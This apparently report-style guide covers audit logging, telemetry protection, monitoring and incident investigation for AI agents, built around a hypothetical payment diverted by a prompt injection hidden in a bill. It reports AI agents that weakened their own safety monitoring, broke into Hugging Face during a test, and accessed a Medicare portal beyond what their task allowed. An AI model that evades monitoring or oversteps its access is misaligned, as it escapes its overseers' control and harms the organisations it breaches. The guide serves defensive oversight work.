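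Standards are still in draft. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained format with optional signatures. A separate IETF draft defines a witness as an independent party that checks a log's Merkle root and countersigns it. Zhao examined an IETF working-group draft on agent identity that requires tamper-evident audit records but doesn't require them to include arguments such as the recipient. A firm could follow that draft and still omit the account number from its tamper-evident record of the $4,200 payment.

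### Keeping telemetry out of the agent's reach

An agent should not be able to change the telemetry about itself or the settings that control that telemetry. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine work.

The basic protection is to run the recorder as a separate process under its own account, so that the agent's account can send records but can't edit or delete them. Dai and colleagues also allowed their agents to reach the outside world only through the logger, and no attempt to connect directly succeeded in 84 runs. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which the agent's machine holds neither the rules nor the keys.

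Coding agents need particular care because the project they edit may contain the monitoring code. A firm can require a person to approve every change to tracing, sampling or alerts, including changes that look like tidying up. It can also check for missing telemetry by comparing totals with the payment service's own log, as with decision logs.

The same separation should apply to people, because an administrator who runs both the agent and the log store can rewrite the log to hide a mistake. According to *aiAuthZ*, a sufficiently privileged user could rewrite its whole audit table, and only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere would reveal the change. Whoever can change the log should therefore not also be responsible for sending the hash to be stored elsewhere.

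Keeping the recorder separate doesn't help once an attacker controls its machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that anything it records after that can't be trusted. Earlier records can still be checked, but only if a copy exists elsewhere, because an attacker who can't alter them unnoticed may still destroy them. A hash stored elsewhere proves that a log existed but can't restore its contents. Responders to the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, for example, could retrieve only some of the attacking agent's logs, according to Kuan.

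A firm also has to decide what the agent should do when the recorder fails. If the agent continues, some payments will go unrecorded, and if it stops, a fault in the log will delay every payment. Stopping seems right for payments, which can usually wait an hour. An agent that only looks up opening hours could safely continue.

### The log store as a target

A log store that keeps prompts can be more valuable to a thief than any single agent. For example, an accounts agent can read only its own mailbox, but its traces may be stored with those of the payroll and customer service agents. Anyone who can search the store can read text from all three, including any passwords users pasted into their requests.

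Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* lists 13 tracing and logging tools, ten of which are open source or have an open-source edition. Firms can run many such tools on their own servers, where secure settings are their own responsibility. Arize Phoenix shows how much the defaults can matter. Version 21.0.0, which came out on 30 October 2026, made three changes:

- Phoenix accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, unless the firm chooses otherwise.
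- It turns on logins if other machines can reach it.
- The administrator must replace the default password before signing in for the first time.

An older installation may therefore be open to other machines without a login, or may still have the default password. A firm that finds one should upgrade it, check who could reach the server, and replace any passwords or keys that appear in the stored traces, since someone may already have copied them.

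Attackers can also target whoever reads the log. A complete trace contains the fraudster's bill, including the hidden line, which could carry a message for an investigator, such as "the finance director approved this change of account". A person might mistake the message for part of the firm's own records. If the security team uses a language model to summarise traces, the line could work as a prompt injection a second time.

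Dai and colleagues' tests suggest that whether a model flags invented text in an agent's record depends on how the reader words the question. When they asked Claude Sonnet 5 only what had happened in the 14 runs with an invented sentence, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time. When they asked whether the record was faithful, it flagged all 14, but it also flagged 5 of 13 honest records, so it isn't a dependable detector.

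A hash chain does not protect against planted text, because it preserves that text along with everything else. The log should mark which text came from outside, and the viewer should display that text without running any code in it. A model that reads traces should have no tools for sending messages or changing records, so that a planted instruction can do little more than distort a summary. Recording events in structured fields prevents planted text from creating false entries. If the software writes each event as a line of plain text, a supplier's name that contains a line break could create a convincing extra entry.

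### Redaction and later investigation

The safest way to stop a thief from reading a prompt is not to store it, but then an investigator can't read it either. The table shows what record of the misdirected payment would remain under each of five options.

| What the firm keeps | What an investigator could learn | What a thief could read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata only: time, tool and outcome | The agent sent a payment | Very little |
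| Text with sensitive parts masked | The money went to an account ending 7302, if the mask leaves four digits | Whatever the mask missed |
| Hashes of the arguments | Whether a suspected account number matches | Short values, by guessing |
| Encrypted text, with the keys stored elsewhere | Everything, while the keys exist | Nothing without the keys |
| Full text with restricted access | Everything | Everything, if the restriction fails |

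Masking usually works by matching patterns, as in halo-record. A pattern for bank accounts would remove the fraudster's account number, the most important detail in the case, but might miss a password that a user wrote in an ordinary sentence. Keeping the last four digits is a good compromise for payments, because 7302 and 1180 are enough to show that the money went to the wrong account.

Hashes limit what an investigator can learn and don't always keep values secret. An investigator who gets the full account number from the bank can hash it and check for a match, but can't recover an unknown number from a hash of the whole set of arguments. If a short value was hashed on its own, a thief can sometimes recover it by trying every possibility. A computer can very quickly try all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers.

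For most sensitive agents, the best option is to encrypt each event's text separately. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only a hash of each event's text in the chain and store the encrypted text elsewhere. They derive a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. If the bank needs to see three events out of a thousand, the firm can release three keys, and the bank can confirm that the decrypted text matches the hashes in the chain. The protection is weaker if a court orders the firm to hand over a batch key, since that key decrypts every event in the batch.

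This arrangement also lets a firm delete text without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* describes a similar method, in which the software erases the encrypted text when a retention period ends but keeps the record's hash, the decision and a note of the erasure. The chain still verifies because it does not cover the text directly. If it did, deleting one bill would make it impossible to recalculate that record's hash.

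Deleting keys instead of text also makes backup copies unreadable, but it's easy to get wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting one event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can regenerate the event key. By the same reasoning, deleting the batch key isn't enough if someone can recreate it from the master secret. A firm that expects to delete individual records would do better to give each one its own random key.

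For the accounts agent, the firm could sensibly encrypt the bill and the messages, and store the amount, the applicable rule and the last four digits of the account unencrypted. Routine checks would then need no keys, and the firm could require two people to approve each decryption. The log of who decrypted what should also be in a hash chain.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that pays suppliers' bills would probably not be classed as high-risk. Article 12 covers what a high-risk system must be able to record, Article 19 how long its provider must keep the logs, and Article 26 how long the deployer, the organisation using the system, must keep them.

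*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and major changes, to monitoring after the product's release, and to the deployer's monitoring. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for certain biometric identification systems: the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves which events are relevant.

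Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), which activemind.legal reproduces, sets the same minimum for deployers. CloudTrail's default retention of 90 days would be too short. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a firm that uses a hosted agent should agree by contract which company keeps which records.

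The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026, and some online copies of the Act are out of date. For example, artificialintelligenceact.eu has shown the old date of 2 August 2026 next to Article 19. The current dates are:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

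A system on the market before the date that applies to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. If public authorities are meant to use it, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not its design changes.

The Act doesn't require hash chains or any other tamper evidence in these articles, although vendors sometimes market such features with the Act in mind. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that adds hashes to OpenTelemetry traces and maps them to Articles 12, 19 and 26(6). Such a mapping may help an auditor find the right records, but it doesn't prove that a firm complies. According to Zhao, more detailed standards on AI logging were nearly finished in September 2026, with an international one in final draft and a European one awaiting approval.

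### Retention and data minimisation

EU data protection law, by contrast, allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and limits how long they may hold it. The July 2026 amendments confirm that the AI Act leaves this law in place. The six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. A firm therefore can't cite the AI Act as a general licence to keep every prompt, or privacy as a reason to keep no logs.

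Much of the conflict comes from treating the log as a single object. Article 12 requires records of relevant events and doesn't mention complete prompts. A firm could keep a record of each event for the full period and delete the encrypted text sooner if it no longer needs it. Zhao similarly recommends that a second, independent record contain only the fields needed to check a given rule. For example, to check where payments went, the gateway needs the account number but not the rest of the mailbox.

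Even after the text is deleted, a hash of an account number may count as personal data if it can still single out a person's account. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether deleting keys satisfies data protection law depends on the jurisdiction, whether the remaining metadata can identify someone, and the firm's retention policy. They present key deletion as a practical method and don't claim that it guarantees compliance.

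A fixed deletion schedule also needs exceptions. The firm might discover the misdirected payment only when the real supplier complains about an unpaid bill, and by then the trace could be days from deletion. As soon as someone reports a problem, the firm should be able to suspend deletion for that run and any related ones, while still deleting other data on schedule. It should also record who ordered the suspension and why.

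## How records support security review and live monitoring

A firm can use its agents' records before anything goes wrong. Before the accounts agent goes live, reviewers can check the records to see whether a hidden line in a bill would divert a payment. Once the agent is running, a security team can monitor the records for such diversions.

### Choosing records at the design stage

Reviewers should first decide which questions they will need to answer, then which records would answer them. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that a detailed log can suit one purpose but lack what another needs. Whether a log is good enough therefore depends on the task, not on its length or number of fields. Later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that nobody recorded.

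For example, a developer who wants to cut the accounts agent's running costs needs token counts and delays. A log could record thousands of these a day without including any account numbers. Wang and colleagues also found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer keep the permissions that allowed an action.

Li and colleagues list eight stages at which a tool-using agent can fail. The list works well as a checklist, and the last column applies it to the accounts agent.

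| Stage | What can go wrong | Record to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receiving messages | Hidden instructions survive processing | The bill as it arrived and as the model read it |
| Signing in and routing | A request gets another session's authority | The authenticated user and session |
| Assembling context and memory | Poisoned notes affect later runs | Each stored note the agent loaded, and which run wrote it |
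| Planning | The agent expands its task | The user's original request |
| Running tools | A tool has more power than the task needs | The arguments and the permission used |
| Loading extensions | A malicious plug-in becomes part of the agent | Each plug-in's name, version and hash |
| Delivering replies | Secrets leave in a reply | The reply and its recipients |
| Storing logs | An attacker's text distorts the log and returns in later sessions | Which text came from outside, and which runs read it again |

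Reviewers can test whether the agent records the listed fields by putting a fraudulent bill through a test copy of it and giving the records to a colleague who doesn't know what happened. The design isn't ready if the colleague can't work out which account received the money, who asked for the payment and where the account number came from.

Wang and colleagues suggest removing one type of record at a time to learn which are essential. For example, if a reviewer can still answer every question without the full text of unrelated emails, a firm can stop storing that text, which saves money and leaves less for a thief to read.

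Microsoft recommends tracking the share of abuse scenarios that telemetry covers. If a firm lists ten scenarios and its records would reveal seven of them, its coverage is 70%. This figure can overstate coverage because it leaves out scenarios that nobody thought of.

### Attack tests before release

Some security tests run a set of prepared attacks against an agent. Agent Security Bench, one of the tests in Wang and colleagues' survey, covers attacks through standing instructions, user input, memory and tools. Other tests change a single factor and compare the results. For the accounts agent, testers could hide the fraudster's line in white text, in the file's metadata or in the covering email, and prepare a bill without it for comparison. They should run each version perhaps 20 times, because results vary between runs.

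The testers also need to read the traces, because the number of diverted payments can mislead them. Suppose no money reaches the account ending 7302 in any of the 20 runs with white text. The agent may have ignored the instruction. The program that converts bills to text may instead have dropped the white text, so the model never received it. Or the agent may have tried to pay 7302 while the test payment service was down. Releasing the agent would be safe only in the first case, and the trace can show which case occurred.

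AgentLeak, by Wang and colleagues, measures leaks of private information in multi-agent systems. It showed that agents can expose such information in their messages to each other even when the final output contains none of it.

Testers also need a list of failures to look for. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends building the first version from traces of the system the firm runs. This seems sensible, since a list written for coding agents would probably omit failures such as paying the same bill twice.

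Microsoft also recommends tracking the share of releases that have gone through a standard set of evaluations. A new model, a changed instruction or an extra tool should count as a new release of an agent, because any of these can change how the agent responds to the same bill. A good result covers only the attacks in the set, so testers should add new attacks as they learn of them.

### Removing permissions the agent doesn't use

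Developers often give an agent broad permissions at first because they don't know exactly what it will need. After a few months, the firm can compare the permissions it granted with those the agent used, and remove the unused ones. It could do this for the accounts agent, for example, after 90 days and 6,000 completed runs.

| Permission granted | Recorded use | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read bills | 5,900 runs | Keep |
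| Pay any account up to $5,000 | 3,400 payments, 3,399 of them to accounts on file | Restrict to accounts on file |
| Edit the supplier file | None | Remove |
| Pay in foreign currency | None, but one licence is due each December | Require approval each time |
| Read the payroll file | One run | Investigate, then remove |

Comparing tool names alone would show only that the agent needs `send_payment`. The arguments show that it almost never needs to pay an account that isn't on file. The one exception is the misdirected $4,200 payment, so this review could uncover that fraud as well as prevent similar fraud later.

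The payroll row shows why firms shouldn't automatically allow everything an agent has done. If an attacker diverted the agent during the 90 days, an automatic process would add the attack to the agent's approved actions.

Removing unused permissions also carries some risk. If an agent didn't use a permission in n runs, a reviewer can be about 95% confident that the agent needs it in fewer than 3/n of its runs. For the supplier file, that is 3/6,000, or one run in 2,000. But this assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, which isn't true for tasks like paying an annual licence fee. The firm should ask the agent's owner about such tasks, test the narrower rules in log-only mode, and then watch for refusals of legitimate work.

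The comparison also depends on complete records. If the agent can edit the supplier file through a shell that the gateway doesn't cover, the "none" in the table may be wrong.

### Baselines and an alert for the payment

Microsoft recommends that firms establish a baseline of normal behaviour for their AI systems and set alerts for departures from it. A baseline is useful only if it measures something that an attack would change.

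Suppose the accounts agent's payments average $3,900, with a standard deviation of $900. The $4,200 payment is only a third of a standard deviation above the average, so an alert for unusual amounts would miss it. The number of tool calls and the length of the run were normal too. The unusual part was the account number, so the firm could use a rule that raises an alert when all of these are true:

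1. The agent calls `send_payment`.
2. The firm has never paid this supplier at this account.
3. No authorised person has confirmed the new account with the supplier.

The payment to 7302 meets all three conditions. The rule also catches legitimate changes of bank that nobody has confirmed yet, but these should be rare enough for a clerk to phone the supplier each time. The rule needs the supplier's name, the full account number and a record of confirmations, none of which are in a default OpenTelemetry trace. The gateway should apply the rule before the payment goes out, because an alert based on a finished span may arrive after the money has gone.

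Other problems are harder to describe in a rule. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried to detect silent failures, in which an agent stops before finishing its task but reports no error. They used simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Their best single signal came from activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. For each step, they measured how far the activations were from those in successful runs:

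z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d

Here h is the list of activations at that step, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations in successful runs, and d is the number of activations. A run's score is the highest z among its steps.

This activation score ranked a failed run above a successful one 79% of the time, compared with 72% for counting steps. A language model that read the runs did so 43% of the time, no better than guessing, and labeled 99% of all runs failures. On failures without tool errors, the activation score's rate fell to 62%.

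This method would be hard to use for the accounts agent. A firm can generally read activations only if it runs the model itself. The method also takes its baseline from successful runs, and the firm might count the run that misdirected the payment as successful until the supplier complained.

### Why most alerts are false when harm is rare

Suppose a large company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, 10 of which are harmful. Even a detector that catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones would flag 9 harmful runs and about 1,000 harmless ones a day, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

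In general, if p is the share of runs that are harmful, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is:

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

With p at 0.0001, r at 0.9 and f at 0.01, this comes to 0.9%. Catching more harmful runs would barely raise the result, but flagging fewer harmless ones would raise it a lot.

| Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
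| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the first detector creates 168 hours of work a day, enough for 21 people. Staff would probably start closing alerts without reading them, including some of the nine real ones.

Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold so that the detector flags 10% of successful runs. At this company, that would mean about 10,000 false alerts a day. They conclude that such a detector should rank runs for human review, not replace it. If staff can read 100 traces a day, they read the 100 with the highest scores.

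The company can also apply the detector only where harm is more likely. Suppose 2,000 of the daily runs include a payment, and these contain 8 of the 10 harmful runs. With the same error rates, the detector would produce about 7 real alerts and 20 false ones, so roughly a quarter of the alerts would be real. The company would need some other way to find the two harmful runs that don't involve payments.

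A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also catches 90% of harmful runs and flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, both would flag about 8 harmful runs and 10 harmless ones. Two language models that read the same trace are unlikely to make independent errors, because the same odd wording could mislead both. A check against the bank's records would be a better second test.

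### How well people and AI models find faults in traces

Once a run is on the review list, someone has to find out what went wrong. The first large tests of this work date from 2025.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. They spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automated method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

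*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could find errors in 148 OpenTelemetry traces from research and coding tasks. Annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace and marked 841 errors. The models had to report the span and type of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for only 11% of errors on average. The models did poorly partly because some traces were too long for several of them to read.

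#### Newer results on TRAIL

Newer models still scored low on TRAIL when given the whole trace. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (May 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% on the research traces and 1.4% on the coding traces this way. When their software gave the same model one span at a time, with some surrounding context, the scores rose to 61.6% and 63.8%.

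The improvement is large enough that firms should probably have models review long traces in pieces. But Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which developed the method, and the scores cover only the errors that the model reported. A model that reported one real error and missed five others would score 100%.

TRAIL's labels also have faults. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in which the agent repeatedly sent a malformed request to the same tool. The annotators attributed the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the model's span in the next two, so a reader who attributed it the same way each time would lose marks.

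Other results suggest that how a model reads a trace matters as much as which model it is. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that filtering out irrelevant steps beforehand raised the best method's accuracy at finding the faulty step by 8.1 percentage points, to 50.0%. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, together with its harness. On TraceElephant, a newer set of failures, its accuracy at naming the responsible agent was 14 percentage points higher than that of the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

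#### Planted and natural errors

The highest recent scores come from tests on errors that researchers planted. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank the steps of a failed run by the words and word fragments in them. On 6,257 failures from Who&When Pro, a larger set with planted errors, the program found the exact step 90.9% of the time. On TraceElephant's 218 natural failures, it found the step 27.1% of the time, still better than the other methods they tested.

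Part of the gap may arise because there are far fewer natural failures to learn from. Planted errors can also leave distinctive traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the eight text-based systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the planted error. A program could learn to spot that break without learning to recognize mistakes. For a firm's own agents, the 27% is probably the better guide.

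Naagarajan and Streif found that a different shortcut, always naming the last step as the point of failure without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. In most of these failures the agent gave up, and the labels placed the fault at that step. They could confirm by replay in only 66 of 596 failures that a particular step had made success impossible. On those 66, the rule did little better than chance. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how well such a rule does on the same data.

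#### Testing the labels by restarting the agent

The tests above mostly treat a person's or a designer's label as the right answer. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, instead measured where coding agents lost their tasks. They took 47 failed runs, rebuilt the state of the machine at many points in each, and restarted the agent from those points a total of 15,576 times. They used the share of restarts that succeeded as the agent's chance of success at each point. If 20 of 32 restarts succeed from just before a step and 4 of 32 succeed from just after it, the chance has dropped from 62.5% to 12.5%. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop.

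Four OpenAI models then read the traces and named the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. At about two-thirds of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. An agent can make a mistake and recover, but a human annotator reported a mistake in only one of those ten runs.

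The annotator was not much better, correctly identifying the decisive step in 2 of 30 failed runs. One person is too few to judge how well people do in general. Some of the decisive steps are uncertain, because Shen and colleagues fully confirmed the largest drop in only 13 of the 47 runs. Still, these results are a strong reason not to treat a reader's first suspicion as the cause of a failure, whether the reader is a person or a model.

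An approximate answer can still save a reviewer time. The method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) picked a step within five steps of the labelled one 72.8% of the time. In a 60-step run, the reviewer could start with the 11 steps centred on the one it picked and read the rest only if those didn't explain the failure.

Most of these tests begin with a run already known to have failed. The misdirected payment looks like a success, so a monitor would first have to notice that something was wrong. A narrow question, such as whether the account number matches the supplier file, is much easier to answer than whether the run went wrong, and ordinary software can answer it every time.

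### Official guidance on who should record what

Microsoft's guidance comes from its Secure Future Initiative, the company's security programme. It asks firms to log:

- the identity behind each request, the time, and identifiers for the conversation and run
- user inputs and the system's responses
- the source of any retrieved material
- each tool call, with its arguments, permissions and output.

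Under Microsoft's guidance, firms should record enough detail to reconstruct an incident, subject to privacy and retention rules, and should follow OpenTelemetry's AI conventions. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out inputs, outputs and tool arguments, so a firm that relied on them would follow the conventions without recording the detail Microsoft recommends.

Microsoft gives less help with dividing the work between companies. It mostly addresses a single organisation, which should enforce the same standard across all its products. The international experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 paid more attention to this division, and concluded that developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects are all responsible, and that none of them can make agents secure alone. The experts' principles include traceable identity and auditability, but they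 acknowledged that practice is less mature when several agents work together or an agent depends on outside components.

The two approaches work reasonably well together for the accounts agent. The developer of the harness should record the model's inputs and tool calls, and the cloud platform should record sign-ins and changes to settings. The payment service should record the full account number. The firm that deploys the agent should decide how long to keep each record and test that an investigator can link the records. Neither set of guidance is law, so the firm would need to put these duties in its contracts.

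### Access for outside reviewers

A firm that reviews its own agents has an incentive to judge them leniently, so customers and regulators may want an outside review. The value of that review depends on which of the agents' records the reviewer can read.

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

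A firm can let a reviewer read its records without publishing them. The reviewer could read traces on the firm's own systems, with bank details masked where the review doesn't need them, while the firm logs each trace the reviewer opens. If the firm has to withhold some records, it should tell the reviewer what kind and how many, so the reviewer can limit their conclusions accordingly.

The reviewer, not the firm, should choose which runs to read, since the firm could otherwise show only good ones. A random sample alone isn't enough when harm is rare. If 10 runs in 100,000 are harmful, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including at least one. The reviewer also needs to search all the records, for example for every payment to an account that wasn't on file.

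## How records are used to investigate an incident

Suppose the real supplier phones eight days after the $4,200 payment to ask why its bill hasn't been paid. The agent had told the user that the money was sent, and no alert fired. The firm now has to preserve its records, set a time window, join records from several systems, list everything the attack affected, and test rival explanations. It also has to contain the harm and notify others without waiting for those steps to finish. The chance of recalling the money falls every hour, so the firm should call the bank before it examines the trace.

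### Preserving records before they expire

The investigator should suspend automatic deletion, then copy the records with the least time left. On the eighth day, the firm's schedule might look like this:

| Record | Kept for | Days left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace and stored text of the run | 14 days | 6 |
| Deleted emails | 30 days | 22 |
| Policy decision log | 90 days | 82 |
| Payment service's log | 365 days | 357 |

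Other evidence, such as the agent's instructions, the payment rules and the supplier file, has no expiry date but is lost when somebody edits it. A colleague trying to help by tightening the $5,000 rule on the first afternoon could overwrite the only copy of the old rule. The investigator should also give the firm's auditor a hash of each copy.

Switching off the agent's machine can destroy evidence that exists only in memory. It is usually safer to remove the agent's permission to pay, copy what the machine holds, and then shut it down.

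The bank, the mail provider and the model provider delete records on their own schedules, so the firm should ask them to keep their records too. The request should cover more than the known incident. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* describes such a demand from American state attorneys general, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. A demand limited to that test would have missed another OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government portal in June, which OpenAI had not yet disclosed.

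### Fixing the time window

The period under investigation should start before the payment. The fraudster's bill arrived on Sunday evening and the agent paid it on Monday morning, but the fraud could have begun earlier, for example if someone had been reading the supplier's email for weeks. A sensible starting point is the last payment the supplier confirms it received. The period ends at the time the firm removed the agent's permission to pay.

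An investigator needs separate times for several events in an incident, because the gaps between them often show who could have acted sooner. In questions to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, Representative Casar's office in the US Congress asked when the test began, when the agent first tried to get past security measures, when it reached the internet, and when it got into Hugging Face's systems. The office also asked when OpenAI found out and when OpenAI stopped the agent.

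All times should be in one time zone. A payment recorded at 09:14 in a New York firm's trace in summer would appear at 13:14 in the log of a bank that uses UTC. An investigator who searched the bank's log for 09:14 would not find the payment and might conclude that the money never left.

### Joining the records

It helps to start with the record the agent had the least control over, in this case the bank's statement, and work back towards the agent. The table covers the case where the firm stored the text of the run and recorded delegations.

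| Record | What links it to the others | What it shows | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank statement | Payment reference | $4,200 went to the account ending 7302 | What did the agent do, and is its record accurate? |
| Payment service's log | Payment reference and trace identifier `7d3e…` | The service received one request from the accounts agent | What did the agent do? |
| Trace | `7d3e…` | The agent read a bill and then called `send_payment` once | What did the agent do? |
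| Stored text of the bill | A reference on the `read_bill` span | The hidden line gives the account ending 7302 | On what input did it act? |
| Delegation record | `del-1`, attached to the call | The user asked the agent on Monday to pay the week's bills | For whom did it act? |
| Policy decision log | `7d3e…` and span `3b6f…` | Rule `pay-up-to-5000`, revision 41, allowed the call | Under which rule did the payment go through? |
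| Mail provider's copy of the bill | Message identifier | The same hidden line | Can the investigator trust the stored text? |
| Hash held by the auditor | Number of records and latest hash | Nobody has changed the covered records since Monday evening | Can the investigator trust the record? |

No single record answers all five questions, and only the firm's own records connect the bill to the payment.

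Entries without a match deserve as much attention as those with one. Suppose the decision log has 37 allowed payments for Monday and the payment service's log has 38 from the agent. The decision log may have lost an entry, or the extra payment may be a repeated request, which its call identifier would show. If the extra payment has no trace, it more likely bypassed the gateway, although a sampler could also have discarded the trace.

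### Listing everything the attack touched

A search for everything under `del-1` finds what the agent did with the same authority. The fraudster may also have sent the hidden line to other agents or put it in other bills, so the investigator should also search all stored inputs for the account ending 7302, the sender's address and the wording of the hidden line.

In this case, the search finds a second bill with the same line, which the agent has read but not yet paid because it isn't due until Friday. A search limited to completed payments would have missed it. The investigator should also check whether the agent saved any notes during Monday's run. A note such as "this supplier now uses the account ending 7302" could divert a later payment even after the firm has deleted both bills.

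The list should separate what the agent read, what it changed and what it sent elsewhere, because each needs a different repair. It should also include actions that remain unexplained. Wednesday's read of the payroll file had no recorded delegation, so the investigator compares its time with the payroll system's log. If that doesn't show who asked for the read, the entry stays on the list as unresolved.

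### Testing rival explanations

An investigator who finds a hidden instruction may stop looking because the discovery is so striking. It is better to list the other explanations first and work out what the records would contain if each were true.

| Explanation | What the records should contain | What they contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hidden line diverted the agent | 7302 in the hidden text and nowhere else in the input | 7302 only in the hidden text |
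| The agent misread a poor scan | A visible number that resembles 7302 | A clearly printed number ending 1180 |
| The user gave the wrong account | 7302 in the user's request | No account number in the request |
| The supplier changed banks | Confirmation from the supplier | A denial from the supplier |
| Someone stole the agent's credentials | A payment with no matching run | A payment that matches the run |

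The investigator should phone the supplier on the number in the firm's file, since the fraudster could have changed the one on the bill. The investigator can use the agent's own explanation to work out where to look, but shouldn't rely on it to choose between the rows.

The table is strong evidence that the hidden line was the cause, and reruns with the line removed would strengthen that evidence. The table doesn't show who wrote the line. The bill's email headers may show whether the bill came from the supplier's real mail system or from an imitation. If it came from the real one, the supplier's other customers are probably receiving altered bills too.

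### Containing the harm and notifying others

The firm can contain this attack by blocking payments to accounts that aren't on file, setting aside the second bill, and copying and then deleting any poisoned notes. It should leave recording on. Changing the agent's passwords matters less because the investigator believes the fraudster never had them, but it takes little effort and the investigator may be wrong.

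The firm should notify the bank, the supplier and the user quickly. A useful first notice contains the time in UTC, the payment reference, what the firm knows so far, and which records the recipient should keep. It should also describe what the firm searched, because "We found no other diverted payments" could mean that someone checked all 3,400 payments or only Monday's. The first notice will probably contain mistakes, so the firm should promise a date for the next one.

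### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The website belongs to a government agency, Services Australia.

OpenAI gave its version of events on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of it. The agent ran on an experimental model, which OpenAI used only internally and without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Nobody had asked it to attack anything, but when it had trouble finding the figures, it found a way to gain non-public access to the Medicare service, then searched technical information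 and source code for the answer.

#### From the breach to the apology

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The table combines this timeline with other reports and gives times in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June, around 4–5 am | The agent fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then gets into the Medicare portal |
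| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the national cyber security authorities |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator know by about this date |
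| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |
| 29 September | OpenAI's apology reaches Australia |

Most reports date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. The entry for 22 September comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

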